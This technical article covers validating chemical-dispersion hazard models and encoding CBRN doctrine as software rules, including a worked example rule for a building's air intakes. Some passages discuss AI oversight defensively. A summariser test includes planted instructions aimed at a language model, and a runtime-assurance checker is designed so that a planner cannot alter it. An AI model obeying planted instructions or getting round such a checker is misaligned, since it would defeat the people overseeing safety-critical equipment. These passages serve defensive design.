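A **plume model** treats a steady release as a cone of gas that widens downwind. The concentration is highest along the centreline and falls away to each side in a bell curve. A **puff model** divides the release into puffs, moves each one with the local wind as it spreads, and adds up the concentrations from overlapping puffs at each point, so it can handle short releases and shifting winds. Two US defence models, the Hazard Prediction and Assessment Capability (HPAC) and the Joint Effects Model (JEM), rely mainly on puffs. A **particle model** tracks many simulated particles through a wind field that bends around buildings.

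More detailed models take longer to run. *Evaluation of Urban Atmospheric Transport and Dispersion Models*, by Urban, Warner and colleagues, compared five urban models on the same releases in Oklahoma City. The two simplest took minutes per release, two others took tens of minutes, and the most detailed took tens of hours or more. Only the simplest are fast enough to guide a decision to close a vent, unless someone runs the slower ones in advance.

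An error in the source term usually directly affects the forecast. For a gas dilute enough to drift passively, doubling the estimated release doubles the forecast concentration everywhere. The relationship is less simple for heavy gases such as chlorine, because a dense cloud slumps and spreads under its own weight.

An error in wind direction can matter far more. Suppose a plume 1 kilometre from its source has a standard deviation σ of 100 metres across the wind. At a distance y from the centreline, the concentration is exp(−y²/2σ²) times the centreline value. A forecast that is wrong by 10 degrees misplaces the centreline by about 175 metres, so a clinic that is actually on the centreline gets about 4.6 times the forecast concentration. If the forecast is wrong by 20 degrees, the clinic gets about 440 times the forecast concentration.

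Ten degrees is not a pessimistic figure, because even the average reading of almost 100 downtown wind instruments in Oklahoma City differed from the observed direction of the plume by about 10 degrees (root mean square). An air base with one weather mast should not expect to do better. Jędrasiak warns that weather forecasts may be too coarse to predict a plume at street level.

Buildings channel gas along streets, trap it in courtyards and lift it towards roofs. A model that ignores these effects may be adequate several kilometres from the release but poor for the building next to it.

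### Three accuracy scores

Evaluators release a harmless tracer gas, measure it at many points and compare the readings with the forecast. Let O be an observed concentration and P the prediction for it, with a bar for an average. The usual scores are:

- **Fraction within a factor of two (FAC2):** the share of pairs for which 0.5 ≤ P/O ≤ 2
- **Fractional bias (FB):** 2(Ō − P̄) ÷ (Ō + P̄)
- **Normalised mean square error (NMSE):** the average of (O − P)², divided by Ō × P̄

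A perfect model scores 1 on FAC2 and 0 on FB and NMSE. A positive FB means the model predicts too little gas on average. NMSE measures scatter, and a few large misses raise it sharply.

Suppose five samplers recorded 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units, and the model predicted 12, 5, 7, 1.5 and 3. Four of the five predictions are within a factor of two, so FAC2 is 0.80. The recorded average is 6 and the predicted average is 5.7, so FB is 0.6 ÷ 11.7, or 0.05. The squared errors average 4.25, and dividing that by 6 × 5.7 gives an NMSE of 0.12.

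Steven Hanna and Joseph Chang proposed the best-known acceptance criteria. They loosened the criteria by roughly a factor of two for cities because buildings make concentrations vary more.

| Score | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| FAC2 | above 0.5 | above 0.3 |
| FB | within about ±0.3 | within about ±0.67 |
| NMSE | below about 3 | below about 6 |

The example passes easily, even by the rural standard. But at the fourth sampler the model predicted 1.5 units and the actual value was 4, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 2.7. If a building's air intakes are beside that sampler and software closes them only when the forecast reaches 2 units, they will stay open in air at twice that limit, however accurate the other four predictions are.

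One remedy is to act at a lower forecast concentration. Suppose a model has no overall bias and its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If half its predictions fall within a factor of two of the real concentration, the real concentration will be more than 5.4 times the prediction in 1 case in 20. A base that accepts that risk should close its air intakes when the forecast reaches about a fifth of the harmful concentration. If only 30% of predictions fall within a factor of two, the minimum under the urban criterion, the 5.4 rises to about 19. Acting at such low forecasts will cause many false alarms, which are tolerable for closing air intakes but not for ordering evacuations.

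### The right amount of gas in the wrong street

Even these multipliers are optimistic for a single building, because the usual evaluation method ignores errors in the plume's direction. Evaluators place samplers along arcs at fixed distances from the source, then compare the highest reading on each arc with the highest prediction for that arc, even if the two are in different places. A model can therefore score perfectly even if it predicts that the plume will go in the opposite direction.

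A buyer who cares about particular buildings needs scores that compare prediction with observation at each location. Hanna, Chang and Sykes, in *Evaluation of HPAC-Urban and JEM with U2000, JU2003, MSG05, and MID05 Tracer*, use the **normalised absolute difference** (NAD). They pick a threshold concentration and count the samplers where prediction and observation both exceed it (hits), where only the prediction does (false positives) and where only the observation does (false negatives). NAD is the average of the false positive and false negative counts, divided by the sum of that average and the number of hits. They set an upper limit of 0.5 on NAD for urban areas.

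NAD weights false negatives and false positives equally. A model with 10 hits, 10 false positives and no false negatives has an NAD of 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. A model with 10 hits, no false positives and 10 false negatives also scores 0.33, although it missed half the contaminated places.

Steve Warner and his co-workers devised the **measure of effectiveness**, which gives separate numbers for the share of contaminated places a model predicted and the share of its warnings that were correct. The over-cautious model scores (1.0, 0.5) and the one that missed half the cloud scores (0.5, 1.0). The over-cautious model is clearly better for closing vents. Needless warnings do more harm when the only decontamination team has to be sent to one of several sites.

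### Field tests in Oklahoma City and Manhattan

Joint Urban 2003 was a tracer experiment in downtown Oklahoma City. Over ten observation periods, researchers released sulphur hexafluoride and measured it at more than 100 places, from 100 metres to 4 kilometres away. In *Evaluation of the HPAC Dispersion Model with the Joint Urban 2003 (JU2003)*, Hanna, Chang and colleagues ran HPAC with all eight combinations of two ways of representing the city and four sources of weather data.

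The best combination used a detailed regional weather model and had an FB of 0.06 and an NMSE of about 3. That bias would satisfy the rural criterion, but during the day it predicted only about a third or a quarter of the observed concentration close to the source, where people have the least time to react.

Most of the eight combinations predicted three or four times the true amount of gas at night and about half the true amount by day. Averaging day and night scores lets these errors cancel. Urban and colleagues found the same pattern in the results for HPAC's two simpler urban modes, although their conclusion swaps day and night. The particle models showed little difference between day and night. A base with round-the-clock automatic vents should ask for separate day and night scores.

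A model can also score well because two errors offset each other, and it could then fail in another city. Hanna and colleagues caution that a combination might do well because it assumes the wrong wind speed and some other error compensates.

HPAC behaved differently elsewhere. Its predicted plumes were mostly too broad in Oklahoma City, but they were too narrow in a 2005 experiment around Madison Square Garden in Manhattan, where the model missed about half of the contaminated samplers. It also predicted no tracer on the roof of a 229-metre tower, where samplers detected some. Many large buildings draw in air at roof level, so passing street-level tests alone does not show that a model is good enough to control those intakes.

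JEM's urban evaluation shows how much a pass can conceal. Hanna and colleagues tested it on four experiments, with 60 combinations of tracer, weather data and model settings. It passes overall if it meets at least half the criteria in at least half the experiments. The results were:

| Experiment | FB met | NMSE met | FAC2 met | NAD met | Share of all checks met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake City, 2000 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 78% |
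| Oklahoma City, 2003 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 59% |
| Madison Square Garden, 2005 | 7 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 61% |
| Midtown Manhattan, 2005 | 6 of 24 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 49% |

JEM passed, though "just barely" in the evaluators' words. It met the bias criterion in only 22 of 60 cases, and in Midtown it passed just under half the checks. The rule would pass even a model that failed on bias and scatter in every city, provided it met the other two criteria. These results don't make JEM a bad model, and the evaluation predates many later software releases. The results are good enough for uses such as sketching a likely danger area, but they are weak evidence for letting software control one building in Midtown.

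The evaluators found that no weather source was consistently best and that more local data or finer weather modelling did not guarantee a better forecast.

### Seventeen models and one chlorine experiment

The Jack Rabbit II trials tested models on a real toxic gas. The US Department of Homeland Security led the nine trials at Dugway Proving Ground (Fox, Hanna and colleagues, 2021, *Overview of the Jack Rabbit II (JR II) Field Experiments*). Teams in seven countries then ran 17 widely used models on three of the trials, using the source and weather data they were given.

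Mazzola, Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Results of comparisons of the predictions of 17 dense gas dispersion models*, judge that the models as a group performed adequately, generally within a factor of two. However, Chang, Hanna and Mazzola (2019), in *Jack Rabbit II Inter-model Comparison Exercise*, list FAC2 values (the fraction of predictions within a factor of two of observations) from 0.20 to 0.80, and only 8 of the 17 models reach the rural standard of 0.5. At any one distance, the highest prediction could be about 30 times the lowest.

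The ranking of the top models is uncertain. Each score is based on 15 comparisons, so the best model's 0.80 and the runner-up's 0.73 differ by only one comparison. Some teams had also seen the data beforehand. In 6 of the 18 highest readings, the sensor had reached its limit, so the true concentration was probably higher than the figure the evaluators used.

A model's accuracy also depends on who runs it. Two organisations submitted predictions from the same model, SLAB. On average, one set was about 12% too low and the other about 54% too high. Accrediting SLAB alone would therefore give little assurance that its predictions will be accurate. An accreditation should cover the model together with its settings and its source of weather data. Automation helps because software applies the same settings every time.

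Mazzola and colleagues add that hardly any chlorine settled on the desert surface, whereas plants or rich soil would remove a good deal. The teams also knew how much gas had escaped, which Chang and colleagues point out is often poorly known in real accidents. According to Samuels, the Army's CSC2 software estimates the source terms itself. To validate such software, testers must run it without the true release data and score the whole calculation.

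### What a pass mark is worth

The UK's Atmospheric Dispersion Modelling Liaison Committee (ADMLC), which brings together regulators, defence scientists and forecasters, recently commissioned the consultancy CERC to re-examine these criteria. The review covered 70 scores, nine case studies and more than 30 models (CERC, *Atmospheric dispersion model evaluation methods report published*, 2026). CERC set its thresholds so that about half of the model predictions would fall within them, or about three quarters in a looser version. ADMLC (2026) reports that these thresholds were close to Hanna and Chang's, although the data were quite different.

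That agreement is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests the familiar criteria fairly describe what models can do. But it does not show how accurate a model must be to support a decision. If half of all predictions meet a threshold, a model that meets it is about as good as its competitors, and they may all be too inaccurate to use for running a hospital's ventilation.

About 50 specialists discussed the results at a workshop in June 2026 and broadly agreed that nobody should use the thresholds as a simple pass or fail. Developers might tune a model to the test data, and poor models in the comparison would lower the standard for the rest. Some thought that a safety-critical use might need high accuracy regardless of how other models perform. They would also accept a fast, crude model that scores badly if it reliably errs on the side of caution, and such a model would suit a vent controller.

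Software that closes vents needs a pass mark for its hazard model. Programmers should base it on the action the software takes, for example by requiring the model to predict at least 95% of the cases in which gas at the intake exceeded the concentration limit. UK regulators have no formal pass mark, whereas the US pipeline regulator applies thresholds more directly to models used in siting liquefied natural gas plants.

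Whoever does the testing can also choose data that make the model look good. ADMLC's specification for the review, in its *Atmospheric Dispersion Modelling Liaison Committee Report* (2026), warns against cherry-picked data sets and reliance on a single score. Dstl (2016), the UK's defence science laboratory, noted that validation samples are typically small and that comparisons involve subjective decisions. A buyer can reduce the problem by deciding which data, scores and limits to use before the supplier runs the model.

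### Neural substitutes for slow models

A neural network can learn to imitate a slow dispersion model. Developers run the model thousands of times with different winds and sources, then train the network to reproduce its output. The trained network, often called a surrogate, may run in a fraction of a second, so it could be used in an emergency even when the original model takes tens of hours.

A surrogate model should be validated against both the slow model it approximates and field measurements. If the surrogate is within a factor of 1.3 of the slow model, and the slow model is within a factor of 2 of the true values, the surrogate can be wrong by a factor of 2.6 when both errors run in the same direction. Suppliers who advertise "99% accuracy" have often measured only how closely the surrogate matches the slow model, and a close match means the surrogate also reproduces the slow model's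 errors.

If developers pick test cases at random from all their simulations, the training data will contain near-identical cases, and the network will look more accurate than it is. They should instead keep whole releases out of the training data, and also whole wind directions or districts if the network will have to cope with new ones. They should also report errors near the action threshold, because squared error over the whole map mostly reflects the very high concentrations near the source, while a small error at the edge of the cloud may change the decision to close a vent.

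A neural network is harder to verify than an ordinary model because no designer wrote down the equation it uses. Testers can still check that it obeys simple physics. It should predict that a clean site stays clean when nothing is released, and that doubling the release of a passive gas doubles the concentration. Testers should repeat the tests after retraining, which creates a new version of the network.

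### Learned detectors and report summaries

A learned detector classifies sensor signals by whether they look like a hazardous substance. It needs testing on each substance it is meant to detect, and with the exhaust, cleaning products, humidity and ageing sensors found at the site.

Testers should also recalculate its confidence figure for the site's own rate of releases. Suppose developers trained it on equal numbers of releases and harmless signals, and on that mix it is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90% confidence. Such a report multiplies the odds of a release by nine. At the base in the earlier example, where a real release happens on 1 day in 10,000, the same report raises the chance of a release to only about 0.09%.

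Language models can serve a different purpose by turning a stream of radio messages, emails and public reports into a short summary for the commander. Jędrasiak wants such a system to separate confirmed measurements from unverified reports, mark uncertain coordinates and keep a history of its assumptions.

Fluency is a poor guide to whether a summary is right. A useful test is to give the model reports whose facts are known and count what it invents, leaves out or alters. Mistakes that reverse the meaning should be counted separately, such as changing a wind "from the west" to one "towards the west", or dropping the "no" from "no chlorine detected". The test set should include duplicated rumours, contradictory reports and messages that contain instructions to the model, since anyone can send a public report.

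Even a summary that passes should not feed the hazard model directly. Ordinary software can copy the wind speed and detector reading from the original message into the model, and the summary can link to them so a person can check.

### Spotting inputs outside the tested range

The results of these tests hold only for conditions like those in the test data. The simplest safeguard is a list of the tested range for each input. If the testers covered winds of 1 to 10 metres per second, the software should flag a wind of 14.

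Checking each condition against its own range misses unusual combinations of conditions. During one daytime period in Oklahoma City, outflow from nearby thunderstorms left only a shallow layer of air for the tracer gas to mix into, and the gas behaved as it normally would at night. The researchers excluded that period from their daytime scores, which is reasonable for understanding the model but means the scores don't show how well it performs on such mornings. Detecting the problem would have required measuring the mixing layer as well as checking the time of day.

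A common check measures how far a combination lies from the tested ones. Suppose strong sunshine and a deep mixing layer usually go together in the test data, with a correlation ρ of 0.8. Let a and b be the number of standard deviations by which today's sunshine and layer depth differ from their averages. The squared distance, known as the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

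If sunshine and the layer depth are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, d is about 1.6, which is unremarkable. If sunshine is 1.5 above and the layer depth 1.5 below, d is about 4.7. Each input still looks normal alone, but the pair is as unusual as a single input nearly five standard deviations from its average.

For neural networks, developers can also train several copies and flag cases where their predictions differ. Because the copies share the same training data, they may all give the same wrong answer with high confidence. When time allows, comparing the forecast with the first sensor readings is a better check. If the model predicted clean air at the north gate but two detectors there are sounding, nobody should trust the rest of its map.

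Testers need to measure how often these flags appear in ordinary weather, because people will learn to ignore one that appears every third day. The software also needs a safe response to a flag, such as asking a person or using a fixed distance that doesn't depend on a forecast.

### SPEEDI at Fukushima

Japan had a system ready in 2011 to forecast where radioactive material from a damaged reactor would drift, but officials did not use it to direct the evacuation. The System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information (SPEEDI) was supposed to get its source term from a separate system that read the plant's instruments.

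On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the plant data stopped arriving. The operators of SPEEDI, Japan's system for predicting the spread of radioactive releases, still ran it every hour, using an assumed release of one unit per hour. The resulting maps showed which way a release would travel but not how large the dose would be.

The government instead ordered people to leave a circle around the plant, which it widened from 3 kilometres to 10 and then 20, all within about a day. On 15 March wind carried a large release northwest, and rain and snow brought radioactive material down well outside the circle, including on the village of Iitate. Many residents of the town of Namie had taken refuge in Tsushima, a district to the northwest that became heavily contaminated. The government first published a SPEEDI map on 23 March, after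 specialists had worked backwards from measurements to estimate the release. It did not tell the people of Iitate to leave until April.

The two main official inquiries reached different conclusions about this. The parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the forecasts, without a real source term, were too unreliable to base the first evacuation orders on. The government's own investigation committee thought that even the one-unit maps could have helped towns choose a better direction and time to leave if anyone had passed them on.

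Both can be right because they concern different uses of the maps. The maps could not show how far out people needed to move, since that depends on the size of the release. They could still have helped a town choose between two roads, because doubling a passive release doubles the concentration everywhere and doesn't change how northwest compares with south.

A town using the maps would still have needed to know when the release would happen. The wind changed direction during 15 March, and a map for the morning would have been wrong by the afternoon. Moving thousands of people takes hours, so residents following the latest map might have driven into the next plume. There is therefore a strong case for using the maps to warn people against settling in Tsushima for several days, but a weaker case for using them to choose an escape route hour by hour. Nobody had validated SPEEDI for either purpose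 without a source term, or told local officials which decisions a one-unit map could support.

In 2014 Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority decided against using SPEEDI forecasts for evacuation and sheltering orders because nobody could reliably predict the timing and size of a release. Under its rules, people within about 5 kilometres of a plant leave when conditions inside it reach a defined level of danger, before any release if possible. Those farther out, to about 30 kilometres, first shelter indoors and then move if measured radiation exceeds set levels.

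These triggers do not depend on the missing source term, but they have drawbacks. A reactor may reach the danger level and then recover after people have left, and evacuation can itself be dangerous. In 2011, dozens of hospital and care-home patients died during or soon after their evacuation. If the order farther out waits for measurements, some people will already have been exposed when it comes. Several prefectures still wanted forecasts, and in 2016 the national government agreed that they could use them on their own responsibility.

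## Turning doctrine into rules and limits for the machine

Doctrine records what triggers an action, what the action is, who may order it, and how people report it so that the next unit understands them. Japan's current rules for reactor accidents, for example, specify which plant conditions start an evacuation and who has to leave. A hazard model cannot supply these decisions. It may forecast that chlorine will reach a school in ten minutes at 2 parts per million (ppm), but somebody must already have decided that schools shut their windows at 1 ppm and that a head teacher can order this without anyone else's approval.

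Programmers have to find the gaps in doctrine first, because they can't rely on software to fill them with common sense, as people who follow doctrine do.

### Procedures that already work like rules

NATO forces use a publication called ATP-45 to report a CBRN release and warn units in its path. According to NATO (2005), it covers attacks, other releases and the exchange of reports with civil authorities. Each type of report has a number and a fixed format. An observer sends a CBRN 1 with the first sighting, staff merge the sightings into a CBRN 2, and a CBRN 3 warns units in the predicted hazard area. Survey results go into a CBRN 4, and a CBRN 5 marks the ground where teams have found contamination.

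The first CBRN 3 is deliberately crude. In the public editions of the method, staff plotting an airborne chemical hazard in a light wind draw a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres. In a stronger wind they draw a wedge that opens 30 degrees to each side of the wind direction, and they redraw it when better weather data or survey readings arrive. The wedge is wide enough to allow for errors that would make a precise forecast badly wrong. The clinic that received 440 times the forecast concentration because the wind was 20 degrees off would still be inside it. But many units will put on masks for gas that never reaches them.

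Fixed formats also suit software. *Enhanced incident response*, a web page by the vendor Systematic, describes a map display that draws the CBRN 3 and CBRN 5 areas and estimates when the hazard will arrive. Civil buyers would struggle to check such a product against the standard because the 2019 edition of ATP-45 is restricted, according to the publication history of NATO's *Reporting Nuclear Detonations, Biological and Chemical Attacks* (2005).

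Every US Marine learns to put on protective gear on their own authority, before anyone has confirmed a chemical attack. *Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Defense*, a US Marine Corps handout for new officers, separates strong signs of an attack from weak ones. Strong signs include a detector alarm, a positive test paper, symptoms of poisoning and an aircraft spraying mist. Weak signs include shells that explode with less force than usual. A Marine who notices a strong sign must put on a mask within nine seconds, and then the full protective suit. Once an enemy has used chemical weapons, commanders at any level may add to the list of events that require masking.

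Marines then keep their masks on until they receive the command to unmask. The Army's version appears in *Conduct Unmasking Procedures* on Army Study Guide, an unofficial site for soldiers. Higher headquarters first gives permission, and soldiers test for vapour and liquid with detector kits. If both tests are negative, selected soldiers unmask for five minutes, mask again and wait under observation for ten minutes. Older guidance on GulfLINK, a Pentagon archive about the 1991 Gulf War, similarly allows units that headquarters has denied flexibility to raise their level of protection but not lower it.

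The unmasking procedure is also inconsistent about how many soldiers to select. One step has the senior person select "one or two soldiers", but a later step has at least two of them unmask. A sergeant would pick two, but a program might pick one and then be unable to complete the later step.

For civilian crews, the closest equivalent is the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, which transport agencies in the United States, Canada and Mexico publish for the first people to reach a crashed tanker. The crew looks up the substance to find the radius to clear in every direction and the distance downwind within which to evacuate or shelter people. These distances differ between small and large spills and between day and night. For a few common gases, including chlorine, another table accounts for the container and the wind speed.

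The guidebook's downwind zone is a square, with the spill at the middle of one side. The centre of a plume can drift about 27 degrees (the angle whose tangent is one half) off the expected line before it leaves through the side of the square. The distances are meant for roughly the first half-hour of a transport accident and don't account for terrain or buildings, such as a valley or a courtyard. They are still a reasonable fallback for software when conditions fall outside the range in which its hazard model was tested.

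US nuclear plants have the most rule-like system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document *Emergency Action Level Development* defines emergency action levels as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers" for declaring one of four classes of emergency. From least to most severe, these are an unusual event, an alert, a site area emergency and a general emergency. The NRC's 2012 training manual, *Emergency Action Levels*, gives staff 15 minutes from the first indications to classify the event. They then have 15 minutes to notify the state and county, and up to an hour to notify the NRC. The shift manager makes the first declaration, and emergency centres take over later classifications once they are fully staffed.

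The NRC's *Nuclear Facility Response* says that a plant has 15 minutes after declaring a general emergency to recommend sheltering or evacuation, but state and local governments decide what to do. This arrangement could change. Power Magazine describes a proposed rule of July 2026 that covers emergency preparedness among many other subjects, and the NRC wants to make performance-based emergency planning available to all reactor types.

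Each action level in the manual has an initiating condition, the operating modes in which it applies, a threshold and a basis. For example, a validated warning of an aircraft threat is classified as an unusual event, or as an alert if the aircraft is large and less than 30 minutes away. A program could easily check the time against the 30-minute threshold. The basis defines "large" as the size of an airliner, excluding light aircraft and police helicopters, and gives the rule's purpose, which is to alert outside responders early. A person facing a case that the threshold wasn't written for will need such explanations, although programmers are tempted to leave them out.

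The nuclear deadlines would be far too long for gas that arrives in two minutes, but the format is worth copying. So is the separation between the person who declares an emergency and the authority that moves the public.

### One complete rule for a building's air intakes

A rule that software can follow needs eight entries. The entries below are for Building 7, an imaginary office block on the air base from the earlier examples. The numbers are invented; a real base would get its numbers from medical staff, building engineers and detector tests.

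| Entry | Rule for Building 7 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A fence-line chlorine detector reads at least 1 ppm for five seconds, or the hazard model forecasts at least 0.2 ppm at the intake within ten minutes |
| Required evidence | Detector: a reading less than ten seconds old and a successful self-test that day. Forecast: the accredited model version, with every input inside its tested range |
| Permitted action | Close the intake dampers and stop the supply and exhaust fans; nothing else |
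| Area | Building 7 only; the clinic and the laboratory have their own rules |
| Duration | 30 minutes, by which time the duty officer must decide whether to continue |
| Authority | The base commander approves the rule in advance; anyone in the building may close the intakes by hand; only the duty officer may reopen them |
| Stand-down condition | Detectors at the fence and the intake stay below 0.1 ppm for five minutes, and the duty officer orders reopening |
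| Default when data are missing | No wind data: close on any detector alarm. All detectors silent: follow the setting for the day's threat level |

The forecast trigger is a fifth of the detector trigger to allow for the model's errors, as in the earlier calculation. The exhaust fans have to stop because they lower the pressure indoors, which would draw gas in around the doors and windows.

One detector is enough evidence here because closing the intakes causes so little disruption. Reports from people are harder to classify. *Emergency Response Inference Mapping (ERIMap)* (2024) presents a method for combining uncertain observations and applies it to a chlorine leak from a tank wagon that has collided with a truck. It puts emergency responders in the same reliability class as a gas sensor, and civilians in two other classes. A rule writer could use this idea without the mathematics, for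 example by treating a firefighter's report as a detector alarm and having someone check a civilian's report first.

The software may act on its own authority for up to 30 minutes. If the duty officer hasn't answered by then, the call goes to the next officer on the list, and the dampers stay closed because the gas may still be outside.

Reopening too late is dangerous as well. Suppose outside air leaks into the sealed building at a rate of half its volume per hour. After t hours in a steady cloud, the indoor concentration as a share of the outdoor one is

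1 − e^(−0.5t)

which is 22% after half an hour. If the cloud then passes and someone airs the building at once, the people inside have breathed about 12% of the outdoor dose. If nobody does so for another hour, the figure rises to about 46%, because gas that has leaked in is slow to leak out. (This counts dose as concentration multiplied by time and ignores any chlorine that settles on surfaces.) It is still sensible to require a person's approval to reopen, but only if that person can be reached quickly and has readings from outside the building.

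The machine's default response when detectors stop reporting depends on the threat. In the earlier example, closing the intakes caused 1 unit of harm and avoided up to 1,000, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a release is above 1 in 1,000. On an ordinary day the chance is 1 in 10,000, so the machine should leave the intakes open if an unrelated power cut silences the detectors. If intelligence staff put the chance at 1 in 100, the machine should close the intakes when it loses every detector. The commander has to choose the setting beforehand, bearing in mind that an explosion could cut the detector cables and release the gas at the same moment.

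### Where the rule fits on Jędrasiak's ladder

Jędrasiak wants services to write their thresholds into standard procedures before an incident, because improvising them in a crisis makes injuries to responders and needless disruption to the public more likely. His ladder runs from a weak signal to confirmation or stand-down, and the intake rule can fit into it as follows.

| Evidence | Jędrasiak's response | Building 7 |
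|---|---|---|
| One unverified report of a smell | Observe and check the data | Intakes stay open |
| The report fits the wind and a chlorine store upwind | Issue an alert and run a cautious forecast | Close if the forecast reaches 0.2 ppm |
| Imagery, a sensor reading or repeated independent reports | Send drones and take targeted samples | Close if a detector reads 1 ppm |
| Field measurements, laboratory results or matching symptoms | Warn the public, isolate the zone, take formal command decisions | Stay closed |
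| Verified measurements contradict the signal | Stand down and keep the records | Duty officer reopens |

Software closes the intakes one or two steps before anyone warns the public, which partly solves the problem of a fast chlorine cloud. The response can also start at a later step. For example, if the first sign of a release is a detector reading of 1 ppm, nobody has to wait for a report of a smell.

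The second step is the easiest to abuse, because someone who keeps phoning in false reports could make the software run repeated alarming forecasts and keep the building's intakes closed all day. A sensible addition would let forecasts alone close the intakes up to three times in 24 hours, after which a person would have to approve any further closure. Jędrasiak also wants every AI output paired with a way it might fail, a check and a named reviewer. For this forecast, the failure might be a wrong estimate of the source term, and the check might be a drone flight past the chlorine store.

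### A checker that the planning software cannot alter

A written rule protects people only if the software can't bypass it. The program that chooses actions, here called the planner, may contain a neural network, a language model and a lot of code that the supplier updates every few months. **Runtime assurance** places a small, separate program between the planner and the equipment to check each action as it happens. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes an influential version, in which a complex controller runs the system while the system stays within safe bounds, and a simple, thoroughly verified controller takes over if it leaves them.

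At Building 7 it would work like this:

1. The planner sends the checker a request that names the building, the action and the rule.
2. The checker finds the rule in a file that only the commander's office can sign. If the rule has expired or the signature is wrong, it refuses the request.
3. It reads the detectors over its own connection, without relying on the planner's figures.
4. It compares the readings, the area and the number of earlier closures with the limits in the rule.
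5. If every test passes, it closes the dampers, starts the 30-minute clock and calls the duty officer. If a test fails, it leaves the dampers alone and reports which one.
6. If a detector has met the trigger and no request arrives within ten seconds, the checker closes the dampers itself.

The last step covers a crashed planner, because a checker that can only refuse requests can stop harmful actions but cannot make the system act when it should.

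The checker's main advantage is that people can test it thoroughly. If it checks eight yes-or-no conditions, a tester can try all 256 combinations and then concentrate on timing and faulty connections. A neural network that takes in a whole weather map has too many possible inputs to test this way.

The checker can enforce limits only if the planner cannot edit the rule file or send commands straight to the damper motors. Language models do not reliably follow written instructions, so the limits have to be enforced by equipment that the model cannot access.

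A checker enforces a bad rule as strictly as a good one. It can confirm that a forecast came from the accredited version of the model, but not that the forecast is right. If diesel exhaust sets off a detector, the checker will still close the dampers. Runtime assurance also works best when the equipment has a state that is always safe. A ground robot can usually stop where it is. An air intake has no such state, because closing it helps against gas outside but can make things worse if the danger is indoors.

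### Rules that conflict or fall out of date

Suppose a fire breaks out in Building 7 while chlorine drifts past. The fire panel starts the smoke-extraction fans, and the gas rule stops them. Engineers can find conflicts like this in advance by running all the rules together on every combination of inputs, but the commander and the fire chief have to agree on which rule takes priority. Smoke inside the building will usually be the more immediate danger, so the fire rule should probably override the gas rule, but then people need an exit on the upwind side.

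Publications also conflict, and some specify which one prevails. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Response* (2016) takes precedence over individual US services' publications unless the chairman has issued more current and specific guidance. US forces under an alliance command follow the multinational doctrine that the United States has ratified.

Doctrine also changes over time, so each rule in the checker's file should carry its source, edition and expiry date. In a memorandum of 27 July 2026, the Department of the Air Force (2026) changed its CBRN defence instruction and overrode any inconsistent Air Force publication. The memorandum lapses after a year, or sooner if the department amends or rewrites the instruction. Software loaded with only the original 2023 text would lack both this memorandum and an earlier change from 2025. If the memorandum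 were loaded, the software might still apply it after it had lapsed.

Allies can also use the same term differently. Several countries recorded reservations to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defence* (2012), which NATO replaced in 2018. The United Kingdom had redefined "dress state Zero" so that troops no longer had to carry a respirator at all times, and it called its equivalent of NATO's Zero "Zero Charlie". A program that used only the NATO definition could have sent British soldiers without respirators towards a hazard, on the assumption that they could put them on in seconds.

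Rules often stay in force after the equipment they were written for has changed. The U.S. Marine Corps handout requires anyone who sees or hears an automatic chemical alarm to mask immediately. That works well when people have to be near the alarm to notice it. Once software such as CSC2 can show a detector's alarm on distant commanders' maps, the rule, read literally, would require people many kilometres away to mask. The handout also assumes that no rapid-warning biological detector is in service, so any rule that depends on this assumption should be reviewed as soon as a unit receives one.

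Updates take time because each change has to pass through several layers. After NATO revised ATP-45 in 2005, the US Army had to replace dozens of pages in its manual, and a software supplier would then have had to update its product. Specialist units may wait longer. A NATO publication on countering weapons of mass destruction cites a 2022 volume on CBRN operations but a 2014 volume on specialist CBRN capabilities. The US Army demonstrated its autonomous decontamination concept nine years after the specialist volume appeared.

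### Software that looks up procedures

With so many documents in force, a program that finds the right one would be useful. *A Virtual Environment with Multi-Robot Navigation, Analytics, and Decision Support* (Smyth, Fennell and colleagues, 2018) describes such a tool for investigators of CBRNE scenes. Drones photograph the scene, a neural network labels objects in the pictures, and another program estimates whether the threat is chemical, biological or radiological. The software then ranks operating procedures by relevance, using keywords from these results and from the investigators, and updates the ranking as new information arrives. The paper demonstrates the tool in a simulated countryside with a train carrying radioactive material and reports no error rates.

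The ranking method, TF-IDF, gives more weight to rare words. In its basic form, each occurrence of a word scores log(N ÷ n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In a library of 1,000 procedures, "chlorine" scores 2 if it appears in 10 of them (using base-10 logarithms), and "evacuate" scores 0.3 if it appears in 500. This works well for finding the chlorine procedures. But last year's edition gets almost the same score as this year's because the wording is almost the same, and "do not evacuate" counts as a match for "evacuate".

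Mistakes earlier in the process carry over into the search. If the neural network labels a fuel drum as a chlorine cylinder, the software may rank the wrong procedure first. Constant re-ranking could also change the procedure on the screen while a crew is halfway through it.

Filtering out expired editions and other countries' documents before ranking would remove many of these errors. A chosen procedure should stay on the screen until someone changes it. If the software uses a language model to summarise the results, it should show the original page beside the summary, because the model may merge steps from two procedures into one that nobody approved. Testers can ask the software about incidents for which specialists have already chosen the correct procedure, then count wrong documents, outdated editions, missing steps and invented steps. Whatever the test results, the search tool should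 not be able to change the checker's rules.

### Whether the person or the machine prevails

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich ordered the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' automatic collision-avoidance systems instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's order while the cargo crew followed their system's instruction, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

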